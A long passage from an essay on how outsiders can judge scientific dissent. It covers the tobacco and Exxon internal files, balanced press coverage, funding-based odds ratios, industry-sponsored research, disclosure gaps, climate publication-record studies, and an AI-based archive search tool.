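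The industry also trained its speakers. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), a paper on a new tool for searching company archives, describes the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", 16 conferences held between 1975 and 1988, mostly in Washington hotels. Hundreds of employees, wholesalers and allies learned to say that smoking and health was "still a question" and that statistics could not prove a cause. At the last conference, the man in charge told attendees to keep what they had heard to themselves. Many of them had never seen a laboratory report, so they could repeat the industry's claims in good faith.

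### How the files came out

The best-known document is Brown & Williamson's 1969 memo, "Smoking and Health Proposal". Its unknown author called doubt "the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind, as quoted in *Fake News*. The memo leaked from the Federal Trade Commission in 1981. It is strong evidence of the company's aims but weaker evidence of the author's beliefs, since a marketing man who thought the science was poor could have written the same sentences.

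A lawsuit filed against Philip Morris in New York in 1964 accused Hill & Knowlton and the research council of conspiracy, but large numbers of internal papers reached the public only in the 1990s. They came out through whistleblowers and through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. By then the Los Angeles Times (1994) could describe the secret 1953 meeting and who attended. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first published research on the internal documents to 1995 and reports that the companies had known their products were carcinogenic and addictive. The 1998 settlement with the states dissolved the research council and required the companies to put their documents online.

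The federal government had access to these files when it sued the companies in 1999. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the companies had broken the racketeering laws, which Congress wrote mainly to fight organised crime. Her 1,742-page opinion found "overwhelming evidence" against them, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. CNNMoney (2006) quotes her findings that the companies had sold a lethal product "with zeal, with deception" and that lawyers had "played an absolutely central role" in the scheme. She called the research committee a "sophisticated public relations vehicle".

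The companies had contested all this in their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), arguing that the government had not met the specific requirements of the racketeering law and pointing to changes they had made since the settlement with the states. Kessler disagreed, banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. After years of appeals, the statements began to appear in 2017, more than 60 years after the Frank Statement.

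Even this record is incomplete, because Philip Morris failed to preserve evidence. The court penalised the company for this in 2004 and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, found 11 executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" at fault.

### Exxon's own projections

In 2015 journalists published internal memos showing that Exxon scientists had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. Much of the argument that followed was about wording. In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes analyzed the company's numerical forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*.

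"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's scientists for temperature projections that also gave the rise in carbon dioxide on which they were based. Twelve documents qualified, containing 16 projections in total: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed publications from 1985 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

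The simplest test compared the projected warming per decade with the warming that thermometers later recorded. But a modeller can get the physics right and still miss the temperature by guessing wrongly how much fuel people will burn. A further test therefore divided the change in temperature by the change in forcing, meaning the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. The researchers multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

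warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

A model that projected 0.8 degrees of warming from 1.6 watts per square metre of forcing would score 1.85 degrees per doubling of carbon dioxide, regardless of when that forcing occurred. A projection passed either test if the 95 per cent confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

Of the 16 projections, 10 passed the temperature test and 12 passed the forcing test. Some graphs contained several projections for different emission scenarios, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 of 12 and 9 of 12. These counts produce the paper's range of 63 to 83 per cent. Projections with wide error bars pass more easily, so Supran and colleagues also gave each one a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and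 one that does no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. The average was 67 per cent on both measures. Eighteen academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69 per cent.

The company scientists' earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming and did worse than a forecast of no change on the forcing measure. A 1982 projection that went to many Exxon managers narrowly failed the consistency test, though its skill score was 82 per cent. The 16 projections averaged 0.20 degrees of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 for the independent projections. Supran and colleagues compared this record with what the company and its chief executives told the public.

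| Subject | What Exxon's scientists had reported | What the company said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Projections about as skilful as those of independent scientists | 1999, Lee Raymond: "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation" |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years (median of 11 documents, 1979–1985) | 2004: uncertainties still limited any objective judgement of the human role |
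| A coming ice age | 1977 briefing: carbon dioxide would make the planet hotter than at any time in 150,000 years | 1997, Raymond: "prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s |
| Carbon dioxide at 600 instead of 450 parts per million | 1982 projection: about 1.3 degrees more warming | 2015, Rex Tillerson: the models were not good enough to tell |

ExxonMobil rejected the conclusion, and its spokesman Todd Spitler said that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong. The company had said in response to earlier accusations that it never suppressed its climate research and had worked openly with universities and the Department of Energy. It had also objected that a previous study by Supran and Oreskes mixed up Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. In 2019 it won a fraud case in New York, but that case concerned what it told investors about the future cost of climate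 rules.

The point about openness is partly right. Five of the 12 documents were published, which is a good answer to the charge that Exxon hid its research. But it doesn't explain why the chief executive dismissed the kind of model that his own scientists were using in published work, and publication makes ignorance a less plausible excuse. The objection about Mobil doesn't affect the statements in the table, which all came from Exxon or the merged company. Two of the study's three authors had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies or supported campaigns against them, which is a reason to check their work. Anyone can do so by comparing the graphs with the temperature record.

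### Why the gap matters, and why it appears so late

De Melo-Martín found innocent explanations for the usual signs of bad faith. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when someone tells customers that nobody knows whether a product is dangerous while telling colleagues that it is.

Goldman's ratio shows how large the difference can be. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of insincere dissenters take industry money and 30 per cent of sincere ones do. Learning that a dissenter is paid then doubles the odds that he is insincere. Suppose also that private papers contradicting the public claim come to light for 20 per cent of the insincere and only 1 per cent of the sincere, some of whom wrote carelessly or later changed their minds. Finding such a paper is strong evidence of bad faith, because it multiplies the odds by 20. Finding none is very weak evidence of honesty,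 because it multiplies them by 80/99, or about 0.8.

The gap has to be real, however. A company has thousands of employees, and a chemist's memo doesn't show what the chief executive thought unless he read it. The dates matter too, because people can honestly change their minds. Exxon's surviving internal projections end in 1985, and Raymond's statements in the table come from the late 1990s. From the memos alone, someone could argue that the company had grown more sceptical in between. That is unlikely, because its scientists were still projecting warming in publications from 1994, 1997 and 2003.

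Such evidence arrives late because it would embarrass the people who hold it. A court can usually force them to release it only after somebody sues, which normally means somebody has already been harmed. The 1969 memo took 12 years to leak, and Exxon's 1977 warning took 38 years to reach the public. Companies also learn from each other's lawsuits, so a later campaign may leave much less evidence. Akselrad and Proctor report that cigarette makers required guarded language in internal papers after a 1970 change in court rules widened discovery. They call writing a memo with future readers in court in mind "eavescasting".

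### How balanced reporting hid the difference

While the files stayed closed, most people relied on newspapers. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how four leading American papers, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They recorded how much attention each of 636 randomly sampled articles gave to the view that humans contribute to warming and to the view that natural variation explains it.

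About 53 per cent of the articles gave the two views roughly equal attention, so a reader of a typical article would have concluded that scientists were evenly split. Another 35 per cent included both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6 per cent emphasised doubt about it, and 6 per cent presented only the human contribution. Over the same years, the IPCC reported with steadily increasing confidence that humans were responsible.

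Quoting both sides of a scientific dispute leaves out the information readers most need. One quotation may represent hundreds of researchers and the other a handful, and readers cannot tell whether a sceptic has a grant from a coal company. Reporters had good reasons for the habit, since it keeps them from taking sides on matters they cannot judge and works tolerably well when two political parties disagree about a tax. But it also lets a company that wants delay get its view into print without persuading the reporter, as long as someone with a doctorate is available to be quoted.

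The Boykoffs measured what newspapers printed, not what readers believed or who had paid the sceptics, so their study can't show how much of the imbalance came from the industry's campaign. A later study by Maxwell Boykoff found that in 2005 and 2006 American newspapers' coverage no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus. The Exxon memos came out about a decade later, so journalists corrected the imbalance without them.

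### Searching the archives with AI

The tobacco files posed a different problem because there are far too many to read. The main collection, at the University of California, San Francisco, has about 150 million pages. INDRA, which Akselrad built at Stanford on Anthropic's language model Claude, lets users search this collection together with others from the chemical, oil and other industries.

A researcher chooses a set of documents, and the model may draw evidence only from those. It can take in about 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, roughly the length of five scholarly books. Every factual claim must link to a document. A separate program that uses no language model checks each quotation against the original text and removes any it cannot find. INDRA also labels statements that rest on interpretation or on the model's general knowledge. In the tests that Akselrad and Proctor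 report, INDRA invented none of 3,643 quotations and attributed about 0.5 per cent to the wrong document. Without these safeguards, the same model misattributed 5 to 9 per cent.

Akselrad and Proctor traced the word "climate" through 241 Exxon documents, where it appeared 1,547 times. They found that the employee newsletter *Exxon Today* had campaigned against the idea of dangerous warming from 1992. One cartoon showed a judge convicting a jar of carbon dioxide because it looked guilty. While Exxon's scientists were publishing projections of warming, the company was telling its own refinery workers that the link between warming and fossil fuels was "only a belief".

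The model can treat misleading sources as reliable. In one test, it relied on the magazines and described Exxon as having treated climate change as a debated but serious subject. Its answer to the same question may also change from day to day. Akselrad and Proctor advise checking everything, and they disclose that Proctor testifies against cigarette makers in court.

INDRA could greatly shorten the time it takes someone to notice a document after its release. A reporter could search for an expert's name before quoting him, and the tool can already match review authors against records of industry ties. But it doesn't shorten the longer wait before release. The public has only tens of thousands of pages from fossil fuel companies, and the disclosure that Kessler ordered from the tobacco companies ended in 2021. R.J. Reynolds added about 161,000 documents to its public website in 2000 and none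 in 2023 or 2024.

### What people could have worked out without the files

In January 1954 an outsider could not have inferred much from the tobacco companies' protests. Scientists still genuinely disagreed, and a company facing ruin would have protested whether or not it was guilty. But an outsider could have seen one oddity in the Frank Statement, where the companies announced that their products were harmless before the research they were promising had begun.

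Ten years later, much more evidence was available. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians published a report on smoking that, according to *Medicine and the Public*, it had decided to address directly to the public. When the US Surgeon General chose his committee, he let the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, reject any candidate it objected to. The committee still concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* notes that the committee issued no minority report. Anyone could then have looked through the research council's published grants for studies designed to test that conclusion. Covington & Burling's private verdict of 1963 largely described work that outsiders could read.

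This would have justified ignoring the companies' assurances, but it wouldn't have proved that the executives were lying or revealed much about individual doubters such as the statistician R. A. Fisher, who advised the industry.

Much of the evidence contradicting Exxon's public doubt about climate science was already in print. Exxon's scientists had contributed projections to a Department of Energy volume in 1985 and published more in 1994 and 1997. When Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, called climate models unproven in 1999, a reporter could have found these publications in a library and asked him why his own researchers kept using such models.

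## How much does a scientist's funding tell an observer?

Company files can take decades to become public, but an article sometimes names its sponsor on the last page, so funding is one of the easiest markers for an outsider to check. To find out how informative it is, somebody has to collect many papers on one question and tally their conclusions by funding source.

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings and found 106 English-language reviews on the topic published from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors scored each review's quality without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written the reviews. The assessors and one of the researchers then classified the reviews' conclusions. A review counted as affiliated with the tobacco industry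 if its authors had known industry funding or had taken part in industry-sponsored activities.

BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) gives the counts for each group, from which the rest of the table follows.

| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Did not | Total | Share "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 29 | 2 | 31 | 94% |
| No known affiliation | 10 | 65 | 75 | 13% |

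### What "88 times" means

The BMJ's news item reported that affiliated authors were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. That is impossible, since 88 times 13 per cent is more than 1,100 per cent. The figure is an odds ratio, and odds compare the reviews that reached a conclusion with those that didn't:

odds ratio = (29 ÷ 2) ÷ (10 ÷ 65) ≈ 94

Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, which gave 88.4. The ratio that most readers have in mind compares the two percentages:

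ratio of proportions = (29 ÷ 31) ÷ (10 ÷ 75) ≈ 7

Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry were seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm. Reviews finding no harm were about 25 times as likely as the rest to have industry funding (29 of 39, compared with 2 of 67). Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* later mistakenly gave this figure as about 90.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio is wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, largely because only two of the affiliated reviews reached a different conclusion from the others. If one more had done so, the unadjusted odds ratio would have fallen from 94 to 61, but the ratio of proportions only from 7.0 to 6.8.

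Goldman's ratio shows how much weight a reader should have given one of these reviews. If passive smoking is harmful, as the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1986, then industry-affiliated authors wrongly called it harmless 94 per cent of the time. Even if they would always have called it harmless had that been true, their verdict could multiply the odds of harmlessness by at most 31/29, or 1.07. The same verdict from an author with no known affiliation could multiply them by as much as 7.5. An industry-affiliated review that found no harm therefore gave the reader almost no evidence that passive smoking was harmless, but it wasn't evidence of harm either.

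The counts don't show that money changed anyone's mind, since the companies may have sought out people who already had doubts. They also don't settle whether poor-quality reviews were more likely to find no harm. Barnes and Bero detected no link between quality and conclusion, but the interval for that odds ratio ran from below 0.1 to 67.5, which rules out very little. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding, which made it harder for observers at the time to use funding as a marker.

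Tobacco is an extreme case. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and colleagues, pooled 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reached conclusions favourable to the product about 1.34 times as often. They did no worse on the standard checks for bias and were somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their results. A reader who distrusted ordinary company-sponsored drug trials as much as tobacco-funded research would discard a lot of good evidence.

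### How honest studies add up to a biased literature

If sponsored studies pass the usual checks and still favour the sponsor, fraud can't be the main explanation. Philosophers of science have used computer models to look for other explanations.

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner imagine a community of honest scientists who use different methods, some of which happen to make a bad product look good. The company that sells the product gives grants to the scientists who already use those methods, without asking anyone to cheat, and they run more studies than their colleagues. Universities reward productive researchers, so newcomers tend to take up the same methods, and over time the whole field leans towards the company.

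Holman and Bruner's historical example is a group of drugs that doctors gave heart attack patients to suppress irregular heartbeats. Companies supported researchers who judged the drugs by whether they made the heartbeat regular, which seemed a sensible measure because irregular beats often precede sudden death. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs were killing patients.

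The Center for Indoor Air Research, a grant scheme that three cigarette companies set up in 1988, fits the model quite well. According to Bero, a board of scientists chose some of its projects and a board of tobacco executives chose others. Of the scientists' choices, 70 per cent dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two thirds of the executives' choices concerned passive smoking, and most of their projects measured exposure instead of illness. An engineer can honestly report that there isn't much smoke in a well-ventilated office. Six of the centre's grantees testified at government hearings, and all of them supported the industry. However, congressional investigators found altered and invented data in one of the centre's studies.

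A company can also leave the research alone and choose which results people hear about. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). In their model, scientists run experiments and learn from one another, while policymakers watch some of the scientists and listen to a propagandist. The propagandist either pays for studies and publishes only the convenient ones, or passes on convenient results from independent scientists. Although every result is real, the policymakers can become nearly certain of a falsehood while the scientists they are watching arrive at the truth.

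Suppose a chemical harms people, but each small study of it has a 30 per cent chance of finding no harm. A company that pays for ten such studies can expect about three honest null results, and has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one. Suppose it gets three and publicises only those. If a study of a harmless chemical would find no harm 95 per cent of the time, each null result multiplies the odds that the chemical is harmless by 95/30. A reader who thinks there were only three studies would therefore multiply those odds by about 32. A reader who saw all ten would find that the evidence favoured harm by more than three million to one.

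Small studies are the most useful to a propagandist. If the company had paid for ten large studies, each with a 5 per cent chance of missing the harm, more likely than not all ten would have found it, and the company would have had no null result to show.

Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, describe the response to a British study which had estimated that non-smokers married to smokers were about 1.1 times as likely to get lung cancer as other non-smokers. The study included only 47 married non-smokers with the disease, so the true figure could have been anything from 0.5 to 2.4. *The Times* reported that the study involved over 12,000 people, under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger". Three days later the industry's Tobacco Advisory Council was writing letters about it.

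Readers can guard against selective publication by asking how many studies the sponsor started. Since 2005 the leading medical journals have refused to publish drug trials that weren't registered in advance, which makes missing results easier to spot. The rule mostly doesn't cover surveys of people's habits and illnesses.

### Three scientists whom the marker would misjudge

Quillette's *Dogmatism Data and Public Health* (2023) calls Ernst Wynder's 1950 study the first in the United States to link smoking strongly to lung cancer. Philip Morris later supported the American Health Foundation, the research institute Wynder founded in New York. An observer who ignored everyone with such support would have ignored one of the people who established the harm. But the 1950 paper came before the company's grants, so they could not have affected it. The case does show that a scientist can take a company's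 money and continue to say that its product causes cancer.

Richard Muller is a better counterexample, because his funding came before his results. Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, had publicly criticised climate scientists and questioned the reliability of the temperature records. In 2010 he helped to start Berkeley Earth, a project to recalculate them. Its early funders included a foundation set up by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who also funded groups that opposed climate rules, and some climate scientists expected a biased result. In 2011 the project reported that the land had warmed by about a degree Celsius since the 1950s, close to what the existing records showed. The next year Muller wrote that humans were almost entirely responsible. A result that disappoints the sponsor is stronger evidence than the same result from a neutral laboratory, for the same reason that the 29 convenient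 reviews were such weak evidence.

Observers could not see Richard Doll's industry funding at the time. Doll, who had helped to prove that smoking causes lung cancer, died in 2005. In 2006 newspapers reported that the chemical company Monsanto had paid him consulting fees for many years, at one point 1,500 dollars a day, while he publicly defended the safety of the kind of herbicides it made. Chemical makers had also paid him for a review of vinyl chloride, used in plastics, which found good evidence that it causes liver cancer but not that it causes other cancers. His defenders replied that he gave the fees to his Oxford college and that few scientists declared such payments then.

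Doll's articles did not disclose his payments from the chemical industry. When the payments became public, some people were tempted to doubt everything he had written, including his work on smoking, in which Monsanto, which had paid him, had no stake. His vinyl chloride review has held up fairly well, since the World Health Organization's cancer agency still lists only liver cancers as proven effects. An observer should check whether the funder had a stake in the particular claim.

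### Criticism that somebody paid for

Between 1997 and 2003 the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) published a long argument about passive smoking in which several critics either had industry money or expressed views that suited the industry. It began with *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke* (Hackshaw, Law and Wald, 1997), which pooled 37 studies with 4,626 cases. Non-smokers who lived with a smoker had 24 per cent more lung cancer than those who didn't, and adjusting for several biases raised this to 26 per cent.

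One of the critics was the statistician Peter Lee. Law (1993), reviewing one of his books in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, had complained that it did not disclose his consultancy for the tobacco industry. Lee (1998) declared it in *Passive smoking and lung cancer*. His main objection was that some women who say they have never smoked actually have. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so these women are more common among those with smoking husbands and raise that group's cancer rate. Lee thought Hackshaw and colleagues had underestimated the problem, especially in Asia, and cited evidence that secret smokers were much more common there.

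They replied that if Asian women hid their smoking as often as Lee claimed, the uncorrected excess risk in the 17 Asian studies should have been two to four times that in the 20 American and European ones. It was 23 per cent in both groups. Lee had also complained that they ignored recall bias, which arises when people with cancer remember more exposure than healthy people do. They answered that studies which ask about exposure before anyone falls ill gave similar results. They accepted one correction from Lee, which raised their estimate from 26 to 27 per cent.

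The exchange was worth having, and a reader could follow most of it without trusting either side. Lee had made specific claims that others could test. His consultancy was a good reason not to take his word for the conclusion, but it did not affect whether Asian and Western studies gave different results.

Copas and Shi, both academic statisticians, raised a different objection in *Reanalysis of epidemiological evidence on lung cancer and passive smoking* (2000). They asked whether journals had published a fair sample of the research. In the same 37 studies, smaller ones tended to report larger risks, as one would expect if small studies with dull results often went unpublished. They calculated that if only 60 per cent of all studies had been published, the excess risk would fall from 24 to 15 per cent. Bero notes that the tobacco industry had been making the publication bias argument since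 at least 1993. Anyone who had learned to treat it as an industry talking point would have found it hard to judge Copas and Shi's analysis fairly.

Hackshaw and colleagues replied that 32 of the 39 studies available by then had reported non-significant results, so journals were evidently willing to print them. The BMJ left the word "not" out of their conclusion, which reversed its meaning, and had to publish a correction, *Lung cancer and passive smoking* (2000). Their reply is fair but incomplete, because according to Bero, passive smoking studies with non-significant results took about two years longer to be published than the others. She concludes that the industry's argument is invalid, but a delay that long means any review will miss some of the latest non-significant results.

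The fiercest dispute was over Enstrom and Kabat (2003), *Environmental tobacco smoke and tobacco related mortality in a prospective study*, which followed Californians whom the American Cancer Society had enrolled in 1959. Among 25,942 women who had never smoked, those whose husbands smoked or had smoked died of lung cancer at 0.99 times the rate of the others. The confidence interval, from 0.72 to 1.37, includes both no effect and the 26 per cent increase, so the lung cancer result contradicted much less than the headlines suggested. The heart disease result was harder to dismiss. The ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.08, which excludes the increases of 25 to 30 per cent that earlier reviews had reported.

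The obvious objection is that in 1959 people breathed smoke nearly everywhere, so the women with non-smoking husbands were exposed too. Enstrom and Kabat sent survivors a questionnaire in 1999 and argued from the answers that this background exposure could not have hidden a 30 per cent increase among women, though they conceded that it could have largely hidden one among men. Fewer than half the women they wrote to replied. In an accompanying editorial, *Effect of passive smoking on health*, Davey Smith (2003) suggested that they might be overemphasising the negative side of their findings.

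Many readers thought the BMJ should not have published the paper, because the Center for Indoor Air Research had funded the later stages of the study. In *Comment from the editor*, the journal's editor, Smith (2003), answered that a ban on tobacco-funded research would be "antiscience". He was disturbed that so many critics called the study flawed without naming the flaws.

Smith was right to ask for particulars. The size of the lung cancer risk from secondhand smoke is still uncertain. In 2024, *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke* put the relative risk at 1.37 and rated the evidence as weak. Its uncertainty interval, which cautiously allowed for differences between studies, ran from 0.94 to 1.99. A scientist who questioned the size of the estimate in 1998 was not being absurd, regardless of who funded him.

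Still, nobody can answer everything a rich sponsor produces. In the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency changed its report on passive smoking in response to valid criticisms from the industry, but Bero thinks the volume of comments probably delayed the report. A sensible practice is to answer a specific, checkable objection once, in public, and to refer back to that answer when someone repeats the objection without new evidence.

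### What a disclosure leaves out

Readers can check a scientist's argument, but they usually have to trust the scientist about how he collected and selected his data. Funding therefore matters much more for the data than for the argument, and a one-line disclosure gives readers little help.

In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama reported that wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of wives of non-smokers. Hong and Bero, in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, used company files to trace the industry's response. The companies wanted a Japanese study showing that many women who claimed never to have smoked were lying. The law firm Covington & Burling managed the project for $30,000. British American Tobacco's chief scientist supervised it, and a Philip Morris memo said his name should not appear in any of the publications. A consultant,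 Lee, received $5,000. The first draft listed two Japanese professors as authors, the second added Lee, and from the third onwards only Lee was listed.

The published paper reported that urine tests had identified 22 of 106 people who said they had never smoked as smokers. It acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry", which was true but left out the roles of the lawyers and the supervisor. One of the Japanese professors, Eiji Yano, had kept the original data. According to Bero, Yano later found that Lee had left out figures that didn't fit, and that the full set changed the conclusion.

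Lee may have been sincere. In a 1991 review for the companies, he called good data on secret smokers in Asia "just about the most important thing that needs doing". He was writing to clients, but his private view matched his public one, so there was none of the contradiction that exposed Exxon and the cigarette companies.

Philip Morris funded a review of sudden infant death syndrome whose author had originally concluded that passive smoking was an independent risk factor. According to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*, company executives persuaded him to write instead that its role was "less well established". He disclosed the funding but not that he had changed his conclusion.

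Enstrom and Kabat's disclosure was much fuller than most. Enstrom wrote that he had taken industry money because he could not get equivalent funds elsewhere, and the paper reported that a California research programme, paid for by a cigarette tax, had stopped funding him. Kabat declared one recent job for a law firm with tobacco clients. In *The limits of competing interest disclosures*, Bero, Glantz and Hong accept that the disclosure met the journal's rules, but they found company documents showing long-standing financial and working relationships with the industry that readers could not have guessed from it. Bero and Hong had grants from the same California programme that had stopped funding Enstrom. Their funding is worth knowing about, though anyone can look up the documents they cite.

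Some journals refuse tobacco-funded research rather than rely on disclosure. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* lists several, including *PLOS Medicine* since 2010 and the *BMJ*, which adopted its ban ten years after Smith called such a ban antiscience. A ban spares editors from guessing what a disclosure leaves out, but it would also have kept Enstrom and Kabat's figures out of the *BMJ*. Davey Smith noted that other researchers could include those figures in pooled estimates, which had generally left out an earlier industry-funded analysis of the same Cancer Society survey, supposedly because of how it presented its results.

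## What can a publication record show?

Disclosures can leave out a lot, but anyone can look up a scientist's publications. Weinel's expertise criterion requires that whoever starts a dispute knows the subject, and a list of papers is the quickest way to check. Climate science is a good test of this method because hundreds of researchers on each side have signed public statements.

### Counting climate papers

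In *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), Anderegg, Prall and colleagues used such signatures to sort 1,372 researchers into two groups. The 903 they called convinced had signed one of four statements supporting action on climate change or had contributed to the IPCC's 2007 volume on the physical science. The 472 they called unconvinced had signed at least one statement or petition expressing scepticism about human-caused warming. Three people were in both groups.

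The team then searched Google Scholar for each researcher's work on climate and dropped everyone with fewer than 20 publications, which left 908 people. This cut-off removed about 80 per cent of the unconvinced but fewer than 10 per cent of the convinced.

| Researchers counted | Share unconvinced |
|---|---|
| All 1,372 | 34% |
| The 908 with at least 20 climate publications | about 10% |
| The 200 with the most | 2.5% |
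| The 100 with the most | 3% |
| The 50 with the most | 2% |

The 34 per cent means little because it depends on which petitions the team collected. The fall from one row to the next is more informative, because if opinion had nothing to do with experience, the unconvinced would have made up about a third of every row. The 2 per cent in the last row represents one man, who complained that the study had misclassified him on the basis of a statement he signed in 1992.

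The counts were rough. A reader of the team's later blog post found that a search for the climate scientist M. Collins also turned up a paper on intestinal worms in mice. A search for the reader's own name returned about four times as many hits as they had peer-reviewed papers, so a threshold of 20 hits is less demanding than it sounds. But such errors should inflate both groups' totals, so they don't explain the gap.

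### Objections and replies

Gavin and Eric (2010), two climate scientists who write for the blog RealClimate, noted that few scientists answer surveys, so people who study consensus often use substitute measures, which may not fit the question. A signature is a crude label, since some people sign because they dislike a treaty and some employers forbid their staff to sign anything. Anderegg and colleagues replied on the same blog that they would rather rely on scientists' public acts than on their own reading of the scientists' work. They also pointed to surveys that reached similar results without using signatures. In one, from 2009, 97 per cent of active climate researchers called human activity a significant factor in warming, though that figure is based on only 77 people's answers.

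The method itself might also have produced the result. Governments nominate IPCC authors for their expertise, while a petition usually accepts almost anyone, so a group made up largely of IPCC authors was likely to have more papers. Anderegg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people who had signed a statement and reported similar results. This was the right check because the original analysis had to assume the views of about 500 of the 619 IPCC contributors, who had signed nothing either way.

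Sorting everyone into two groups hides a range of positions. A physicist who expects only mild warming and an engineer who denies that carbon dioxide traps heat could both count as unconvinced. *Labeling opinions in the climate debate* adds that polarised labels make the debate more combative. Anderegg and colleagues answered that people often use such simplifications, as with Democrats and Republicans, and that almost nobody belonged to both groups. The small overlap shows that the groups are distinct, but it doesn't show that the people within each one agree.

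Some critics suspected that journals reject dissenting papers, so a short record could be a sign of censorship. Anderegg and colleagues replied that Google Scholar includes journals that welcome dissenters. They also compared people's training, which journals can't influence. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30 per cent had no documented doctorate in a natural science, compared with about 5 per cent in a survey of published climate researchers. The comparison is slightly unfair, since people who have published research are more likely to have doctorates than people who have signed a petition. Still, it suggests that many of the unconvinced would have had short records whatever the journals did, though it doesn't show that editors treated the well-qualified ones fairly.

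Citations are a bigger problem, because a majority can collect more of them without anyone behaving badly. Suppose that 90 scientists on one side of a question and 10 on the other are equally good, and that each writes one paper with 18 references. The 90 cite only one another. The 10 divide their references equally between the two sides, because they have to discuss the view they reject. The average number of citations is then:

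majority paper = (90 × 18 + 10 × 9) ÷ 90 = 19

minority paper = (10 × 9) ÷ 10 = 9

A critic named Aarstad made a more basic objection, that the majority may turn out to be wrong. Anderegg and colleagues replied that risk management is a better guide than waiting to see who was right (abstract reprinted in Climate Change Psychology, 2010). That is sensible advice for a government, but it doesn't show that a count of papers measures truth. The count also can't settle a dispute in which highly cited researchers take both sides, as they do over AI risk.

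### Petitions and press coverage

Petition organisers like to advertise the number of signatures, so it helps to check who signed. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995 claimed to refute the scientific consensus on climate change. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) report in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* that many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields and 12 denied signing it. The Oregon petition has more than 31,000 names, but anyone with a bachelor's degree in a science could sign, and millions of Americans have one. A reader can't tell whether 31,000 is a lot without knowing how many eligible people saw the petition and declined to sign.

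Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared publication records with press coverage. They took the names of 386 contrarians from three public sources:

- speakers at climate conferences held by the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that opposes climate regulation;
- lead authors of a 2015 report by the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, a group that disputes the IPCC's findings;
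- people profiled by DeSmog, a website that documents climate disinformation.

The list therefore included politicians and business people as well as scientists. For comparison, Petersen and colleagues took the 386 most cited authors from about 200,000 papers on climate change.

Only 224 of the contrarians had any papers in the database. They had published 3,367 papers, which had 130,833 citations. The 224 most cited scientists had published 12,665 papers, which had 992,206 citations. The contrarians averaged about 39 citations per paper and the scientists about 78. This is roughly the same two-to-one gap as in the invented example above, so it may be weak evidence of a difference in quality.

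Petersen and colleagues had picked the scientists for their citations, so the scientists were bound to show greater authority than the contrarians. In an addendum, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) agree that presenting this as a finding would be tautological. A more useful result is that 162 of the 386 prominent contrarians had no indexed paper on climate.

The addendum also explains that the team took 226 names from the Heartland conferences and the 2015 report, and the other 160 from DeSmog. The team used "contrarian" to mean someone who opposes the majority view, whatever that person's expertise or politics. Eight people qualified for both groups, some because they had been confused with namesakes and a few because they had done highly cited climate research. The team left all eight among the contrarians. It had already issued a correction removing individuals' names from some of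 the figures.

Press coverage depended heavily on which publications the team counted.

| People compared | Media counted | Articles featuring contrarians | Articles featuring scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group | All, including blogs | 26,072 | 17,530 |
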